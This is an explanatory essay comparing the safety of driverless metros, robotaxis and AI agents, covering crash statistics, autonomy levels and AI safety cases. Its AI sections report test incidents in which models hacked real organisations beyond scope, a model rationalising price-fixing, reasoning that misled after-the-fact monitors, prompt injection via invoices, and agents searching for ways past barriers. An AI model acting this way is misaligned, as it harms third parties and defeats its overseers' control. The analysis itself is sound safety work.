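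*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) notes that there were still no approved standards for certifying autonomous trains. The paper discusses the proposal by Peleska and colleagues and considers full certification under UL 4600 out of reach for now.

A driverless main-line train must also detect when it has hit something, as Rio Tinto's trains do. In *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment*, Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues (2026) rolled a freight wagon over 60 objects, including wood, steel, roof tiles and animal bones. A neural network used the wagon's vibration to distinguish these events from normal running with an average accuracy of 99.6%, compared with 85% and 89% for two simpler methods. But the wagon was empty and rolled at no more than 15 km/h, and the data included only 96 examples of normal running. Even an error rate of 0.4% could cause frequent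 false alarms on a train that crosses hundreds of sets of points a day.

No main-line passenger railway appears to run regular services without a driver. Herrmann and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that runs Germany's rail network, wrote in February 2026 that fully automated operation was "not yet state-of-the-art" on main lines. They cite metros, an airport-style people mover and Rio Tinto's railway as working examples.

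### Where a robotaxi may drive

Automation has gone further in robotaxis than in main-line trains, although a city street is much more open than a railway. This is partly because cars can stop in a shorter distance. A car travelling at 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and a braking rate of 7 m/s², stops in about 21 m. Its sensors therefore have to recognise a pedestrian across a junction, while a train's have to recognise one more than a kilometre away. A car can also steer around an obstacle.

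Developers limit the task further by defining an operational design domain, the conditions under which an automated vehicle is designed to work, which can include districts, types of road, speeds and weather. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the largest US service for which mileage figures are available. Its cars are at level 4 on the car industry's scale of automation, meaning they drive without human supervision but only under certain conditions. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's safety record comes from cars driving only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The map shows where to expect lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so the car can use its sensors mainly to detect what moves or has changed.

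When a robotaxi can't interpret a scene, it can request help from remote staff, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round. The car still drives itself, so a poor radio link delays it but doesn't make it lose control. If help doesn't come or something breaks, the car has to reach a safe state by itself, usually by pulling over and stopping.

Stopping is a weaker safeguard for a car than for a metro train. Automatic train protection (ATP) keeps other trains away from a stationary one, but no equivalent system keeps other drivers from hitting a stationary car. A stopped car may also block an ambulance, and a fast road with no hard shoulder may have no safe place to stop.

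### The crash statistics

Robotaxis can't avoid every collision, so their developers compare their crash rates with those of human drivers rather than try to prove that a collision is impossible. The two most recent studies cover Waymo. One is by the company itself, and the other is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

| | Waymo | IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) |
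|---|---|---|
| Driverless distance | 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026 | About 50 million miles, 2021 to 2024 |
| Cities | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | The same without Atlanta |
| Comparison group | All human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways | Human drivers in the same places and period, 222 billion miles |
| Main result | 82% fewer crashes with an injury | 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police |

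The agreement on injuries is encouraging because IIHS used its own method and found 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The last figure appears to be based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Because the count is so small, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

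Counting crashes fairly is difficult because companies must report scrapes that most drivers would never mention. IIHS removed hundreds of duplicate reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 qualified. Waymo instead raised the human injury crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Even without this adjustment, its cars had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

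The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different periods and count different crashes, which may explain some of the gap. Waymo also weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, and busy districts generally have more crashes.

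Almost half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the total includes those in which someone drove into the back of a robotaxi.

### School buses and closed lanes

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a collision. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, when children might have been crossing. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, and the recall filing listed no collisions. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine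 Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Later that month California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). The state said that three of the cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Within days Waymo issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The company said that nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

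A metro operator knows when a section is closed because its own staff closed it, and the signalling keeps trains out. On a road, a driverless car has to understand cones put out by the highway authority and hand signals from police officers. When it doesn't, every car with the same software may make the same mistake, whereas a careless human driver is a danger only where that person drives.

### Two readings of the same miles

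IIHS concludes that, on a limited scale, these cars are safer than human drivers, who can be drowsy, distracted or impaired. On this reading, the closed track was one way to achieve safety, and a machine that performs well enough doesn't need it. The evidence that the cars reduce ordinary injury crashes in the cities studied is strong. The reduction of around 80% is too large to explain by differences in reporting, and an independent body found it using a different method.

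One reason for more scepticism is that the comparison group includes drunk drivers and old cars with few safety features. Someone choosing a taxi might want to know how the robotaxi compares with a sober professional in a new car, but Waymo says no public figures allow a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. Its statistics also don't show how its cars perform in snow, which rarely falls in these cities, and they exclude freeways, where the failures of November 2026 occurred.

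The mileage is also too low to measure a modest difference in the death rate. Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for each road death, so even 271 million miles would include only about three at the average rate. Those miles also come from several years of changing software, and a new version can introduce a fault that the old ones didn't have.

The good results apply to one company. The IIHS data include 50 crashes by Cruise, a competitor, that people would normally report to the police, but outsiders can't calculate Cruise's crash rate because companies don't have to publish their mileage. IIHS considers the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

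Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and uses crash rates only as a later check. Metro engineers work in a similar order, but they can aim for a much lower rate of failure. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 100,000 hours. The strictest class of railway safety function allows at most one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The two figures measure different things, since many of the crashes were other people's fault, but the gap between them shows why society accepts robotaxis by comparing them with human drivers, while metro signalling has to meet a separate standard.

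Robotaxis can be judged this way because their task remains narrow. The passenger chooses a destination, and the car can do little except steer, accelerate, brake and signal. Traffic law defines much of what it should do, and crashes are easy to recognise and count. A record of millions of miles can therefore support a prediction about the next million, as long as they are on the same kinds of road. When Waymo moved onto freeways, it could no longer answer the most important questions from its record on city streets.

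## AI agents: what is lost when the environment is not closed

A robotaxi has only a few controls, even on a busy street, while an AI agent can use almost any software that a person can. Most agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read, write and plan in ordinary language. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that includes one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. An agent might fetch a web page, run code or click a button on someone's behalf.

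Suppose a manufacturer hands its purchasing to an AI agent that monitors stock, emails suppliers for quotes, places orders and pays invoices from the company's account. Driverless metros won approval because they had a sealed boundary, a list of hazards, a state that equipment could measure, a fixed task and a safe way to stop. Engineers have four decades of experience with driverless trains but hardly any with purchasing agents, so they must mostly infer how far the agent meets these conditions.

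### A boundary that lets strangers in

A metro's fence keeps unauthorized people off the track. The purchasing agent cannot be closed off in this way, because suppliers must be able to write to it. Anyone who knows its email address can therefore send it text, and a language model receives instructions and information in the same form. An invoice might contain an instruction to send future payments to a different account. Software that extracts only the amount and the invoice number would ignore the instruction, but the agent might follow it.

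A software boundary is also easy to get wrong without anyone noticing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes four incidents during tests of hacking ability. The models had to find information hidden on a target machine in a fictional scenario. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

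Railway staff can find a hole in a fence by walking along it, whereas Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed some other runs that had internet access. The company eventually scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious as the four. Anthropic believes none of the four would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, which supports the case for a sealed boundary.

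According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a similar exercise, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The models in both sets of tests were told to hack something and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released products, so these rates don't apply to an agent buying steel.

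### Hazards, and the state of the world

The hazards in IEC 62267, the safety standard for driverless metros, came from asking what a driver or attendant would otherwise have done. A manufacturer using an AI agent to buy steel could ask the same about its human buyer, and would probably list duplicate orders, wrong addresses, forged invoices and overspending. But an agent can also do harm through a series of permitted actions. An engineer checking a station with 20 train routes has 190 pairs of routes to examine for conflicts. The agent's possible actions include every email it could write, so no one can check every combination. It might ask another steel buyer about delivery times and, a few messages later, agree with that buyer on what both will pay. That agreement could be illegal even if each email passed a check.

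Similarly, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 found reasons to engage in price-fixing in a business exercise run as a test, although it had previously described the practice as unethical. Before the incidents, the company's hacking tests had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no intended solution within its scope. The company has since added one and thinks that other gaps probably remain.

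A metro's control system relies on each train's position, speed and door status, all of which equipment can measure. The purchasing agent has to establish whether a supplier has accepted an order and whether the goods are on the lorry, mostly from what other people write, which it can misread. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a concern if an agent has to read scanned invoices. The questions were selected so that a failure would be surprising, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary paperwork.

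The agent's own state is even harder to measure. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, but this may not reliably show a supervisor what they believe. In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. By September, the company thought it should not have made such strong claims based on that reasoning. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 had dismissed considerable evidence that its surroundings were real.

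Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. A second new type, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The fault is somewhat like the one in Yokohama, where the signal for the train's direction came from wires that did not control the motors.

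### Stopping halfway through a purchase

A metro train's task is a list of stops. An agent told to keep the factory supplied at a reasonable cost must decide what is reasonable, whom to approach and what to do when the usual steel is unavailable. The manufacturer could specify the task completely by having the agent order 200 bars from one supplier whenever stock falls below 500, but a few lines of ordinary software could do that.

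An agent is also harder to stop safely when its task is open. Suppose it is changing a factory's steel supplier. It gives notice to the old supplier, places an order with the new one and pays the deposit required before shipping. The factory has enough steel for 20 days, and delivery takes 15. If someone halts the agent after it has given notice, the staff have five days to discover this and complete the switch themselves, or production will stop before the new steel arrives. A halt between the order and the deposit may be worse, because the order will look complete to anyone who checks, even though the supplier won't ship until it is paid.

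Restarting the agent is also risky. If a payment went through but the halt prevented the agent from recording it, the agent may pay again. Programmers give each payment a unique number so that the bank can reject a duplicate. They can also undo an unfinished series of changes in a single database, but not an email that a supplier has read.

The order of the steps can make a halt less harmful. If the agent signs the new supplier before giving notice to the old one, a halt in between leaves the factory with two suppliers, which costs money but keeps production going. Metro designers do something similar with non-stopping areas, which a train may enter only if it can clear them completely. The designers know in advance where those areas are, but an agent that makes its own plans creates new points where it should not stop, and would have to recognise each of them.

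An agent may also need a way to stop itself. In one of the four incidents, Anthropic says, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. For a fully autonomous agent, Feng and colleagues would give the user an emergency off-switch that shuts down all activity. They leave open how to design the switch, including how it would shut the agent off.

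### What autonomy levels measure

Feng and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy for agents, defined by the user's role. To show that a developer can choose the level, they describe one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, handling the same request at all five levels. The purchasing agent can also be described at each level.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does when steel runs low |
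|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Looks up prices when the buyer asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the buyer, who can take over its part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Runs the purchase, asking the buyer about preferences such as price or speed |
| 4 | Approver | Chooses the supplier and asks the buyer to approve the order |
| 5 | Observer | Buys the steel, while the buyer can only read the log or switch it off |

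The railway grades of automation divide the functions of a specified system between staff and equipment, so engineers must know what the functions are before they can apply the grades. The table looks similar, but Feng and colleagues measure how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user, whatever the work is. They deliberately separate this from the agent's capability and its surroundings. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision, while one with many powerful tools has low autonomy if it keeps asking for advice.

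A GoA4 metro would not necessarily be at level 5, because its controllers can add trains and change the intervals between them, and under the British principles someone must authorise a train to continue after an obstacle alarm. If the controllers count as the users, the metro is closer to level 4. A low level does not guarantee human involvement, because an agent's user can be another AI agent.

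Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. One exception they allow is an agent in a "closed environment", such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world. A metro is closed in a different sense, because its fences keep the outside world off the track and its rails limit what a train can do. It still carries real passengers, and a mistake can kill them. A simulated purchasing department would be closed in Feng's sense, but it couldn't buy real steel.

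Other scales measure other things. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) borrows Feng's levels to sort companies' own agents by risk, requires stricter controls at higher levels, and cites the car industry's automation levels as evidence that such a scale can anchor regulation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, includes a scale that runs from a single automated task to all tasks without oversight. The scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) limits how independently an agent may proceed with an action, which is separate from whether it has permission to take part in the action at all. At A1 the agent can only analyse and propose, at A2 it needs approval for any consequential action, and at A3 it can act alone within a "bounded authority envelope". This is closer to the railway approach, since somebody has to specify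 the envelope, but it doesn't list the functions needed to do the job safely.

Feng and colleagues also propose certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue one after testing the agent and examining the developer's evidence. A new tool or a new environment could invalidate the certificate, much as a railway's safety case is reopened when its use changes. But the certificate would show only how much the agent involves its user. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs just one simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

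### Safety cases for advanced AI

Anthropic has published documents that resemble safety cases for its models. They deal mainly with misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims or habits its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that such behaviour posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing substantially to a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited.

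Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone undetected. The company gives four arguments for this, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. The seventh claim is that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat. A railway has to make the same claim about its list of hazards, but it can draw on long experience of how trains hurt people.

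The claims also differ in strength. Railway engineers have to argue for a numerical limit on dangerous failures, whereas Anthropic uses phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". The company's overall rating for this risk rose from very low in February to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR's review of the August argument came out on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because safeguards or training would prevent one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

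A railway equivalent would be to approve a train because it is too slow to hurt anyone. That can be a good reason, but it doesn't show that the brakes work, and it no longer applies when a faster train arrives. AI models are quickly getting more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research itself. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

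METR's October review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. METR is not a regulator, and a critical review from it doesn't stop a company from using a model. On Paris Line 1, by contrast, the operator needed official approval before driverless trains could carry passengers.

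Railway assessors also check safety cases against agreed standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A good test score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test. If Cotra is right, an independent body that could refuse approval would be of limited help until it knew what evidence to demand.

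### A proof that nobody has to take on trust

In mathematics, AI can work alone and people can still trust the result. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which much of theoretical computer science had relied on since 1999.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle made of switches and rules. Each rule lists three switches with a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its listed position. Solving the puzzle means determining whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but under the hypothesis the work must still grow exponentially, meaning that for some constant c greater than zero, no method can solve every puzzle with n switches in fewer than about 2^(cn)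 steps. The refutation shows that no such constant exists.

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it doesn't matter how the AI found the proof or whether anyone was watching. The B method gave the software of Paris Line 14 the same advantage. Proof checking also meets the conditions for driverless operation more fully than a metro does. The checker takes only formal proofs as input, the only hazard it has to catch is an invalid step, the whole proof can be inspected, and the statement to prove is fixed. If the proof fails or someone switches off the AI, only computing time is lost.

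*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that people still have to make sure the formal statement means what they think it means. The order of a few words can be decisive. "There is a fast method that solves every puzzle" is a remarkable claim, but "For every puzzle there is a fast method that solves it" is trivial, because the method for each puzzle could just contain the answer. Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement, so it would not reveal that someone had formalized the wrong one.

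A correct proof may also be hard to learn from. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts a form of raw research data. The company asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand this one. He recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and the team rewrote it before publication. A working group plans to produce a fully readable proof.

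In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) contrasts the break-ins during tests with an earlier set of AI proofs that people could check independently. Taylor, who runs an AI company, wants public testing tools that include formal checks of reasoning. These would help where someone can state exactly what a system must do. But the results of the hacking tests were also easy to check, since a model had either found the hidden information or not, and the harm came from what the models did to find it. A mathematician can use a proof however the AI arrived at it, but a manufacturer has to care how its agent obtained a low price.

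### Tasks with no answer to check

Success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to how well AI does other work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

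METR found a similar difference in November. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easier when a computer can check them.

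Purchasing includes both kinds of task. A computer can check whether an invoice matches an order, but nobody can check today whether a new supplier will still be reliable in two years. The company could therefore give an agent the invoices and leave the choice of suppliers to its staff. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, so this division may change. Better judgement would make the agent more useful and prevent some mistakes, but strangers could still email it just as easily.

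### Narrow permissions and counted mistakes

The manufacturer can restore some of the closure by limiting what the agent can do. Suppose it may pay only approved suppliers, up to £5,000 an order and £20,000 a week. The bank should enforce these limits, for the same reason that automatic train protection (ATP) is separate from the equipment that drives the train. Even if the agent misunderstands everything it reads, it can't pay out more than £20,000 in a week or send money to a stranger. Without the weekly limit, the agent could split a £50,000 purchase into ten orders of £5,000.

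These limits cover only payments. The agent could still cancel a contract, reveal one supplier's prices to another or fail to order something the factory needs. The limits also make the agent less useful, because it cannot buy from a cheaper supplier that nobody has approved, and it has to ask a person for help if every approved supplier runs out of steel.

That person may not pay much attention. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep approvals from becoming rubber-stamping, and how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are important enough to need approval. They also raise the possibility that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Glasgow's controllers would face a milder version of this problem, with obstacle alarms that are nearly always false but no agent trying to persuade them.

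An AI agent might not need a closed environment, since robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on open streets. Kapoor and colleagues treat resistance to self-driving cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as an example of putting the status quo ahead of progress. The manufacturer could likewise compare its agent's error rate with that of human buyers. If the buyers make a mistake in 1% of orders and the agent in 0.5%, 10,000 comparable orders each would produce about 100 mistakes by the buyers and 50 by the agent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

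This is probably the best argument for letting agents handle routine purchases. It works for mistakes that are frequent, small and easy to recognise. It applies much less to a single disastrous contract, which might not occur in the first 10,000 orders, or to an illegal agreement that nobody discovers. The evidence for robotaxis also comes from a limited operational design domain. A similar limit for the agent would specify products, suppliers and amounts, which brings back narrow permissions and their drawbacks.

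### A machine that looks for a way round

Unlike a train, an AI agent has a goal and searches for ways to achieve it. A train stops where its authority to move ends, and it keeps going if its brakes fail. The agent's searching weakens the metro precedent more than any other difference between the two, but it also makes agents useful. Feng and colleagues describe a level 5 agent as one that responds to an obstacle by trying solutions until one works, or by changing its approach to avoid the obstacle.

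Engineers rate a safety barrier by how often it fails, which can understate the risk from an agent that searches for ways past it. If each way past a barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a random fault that tests the barrier once has that same chance of getting through. An agent that tries 500 different ways has a 39% chance of finding one that works, assuming the chances are independent. Two barriers that rarely fail together by accident may offer less protection against an agent that looks for a way to defeat both.

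Anthropic identified recklessness in the incidents, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It then built simulations of the incidents, including tasks that a model could complete only by going outside the permitted scope. In the simulation of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems.

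However, in the same investigation, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. The models were trying too hard to do what people had asked. Searching for ways to reach a goal is also not dangerous in itself. An AI looking for a proof can try any number of bad arguments, because the proof checker Lean rejects them all. The search becomes dangerous when the boundary has gaps and the agent can do harm beyond it.

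Metros have always had to deal with goal-seeking passengers. People hold doors open, climb down to fetch things they have dropped and let themselves out of stalled trains. Designers can plan for this because they know roughly what a person can climb, force or reach. METR's main reason for reassurance about Anthropic's models also depended on limited abilities, in this case what the models could not yet do. But models' abilities change more from one year to the next than people's do.

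An agent can also follow a written limit, whereas a train needs a physical or technical one because it cannot understand instructions. For example, an agent can apply an instruction not to deal with a certain supplier to situations that nobody listed in advance. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.
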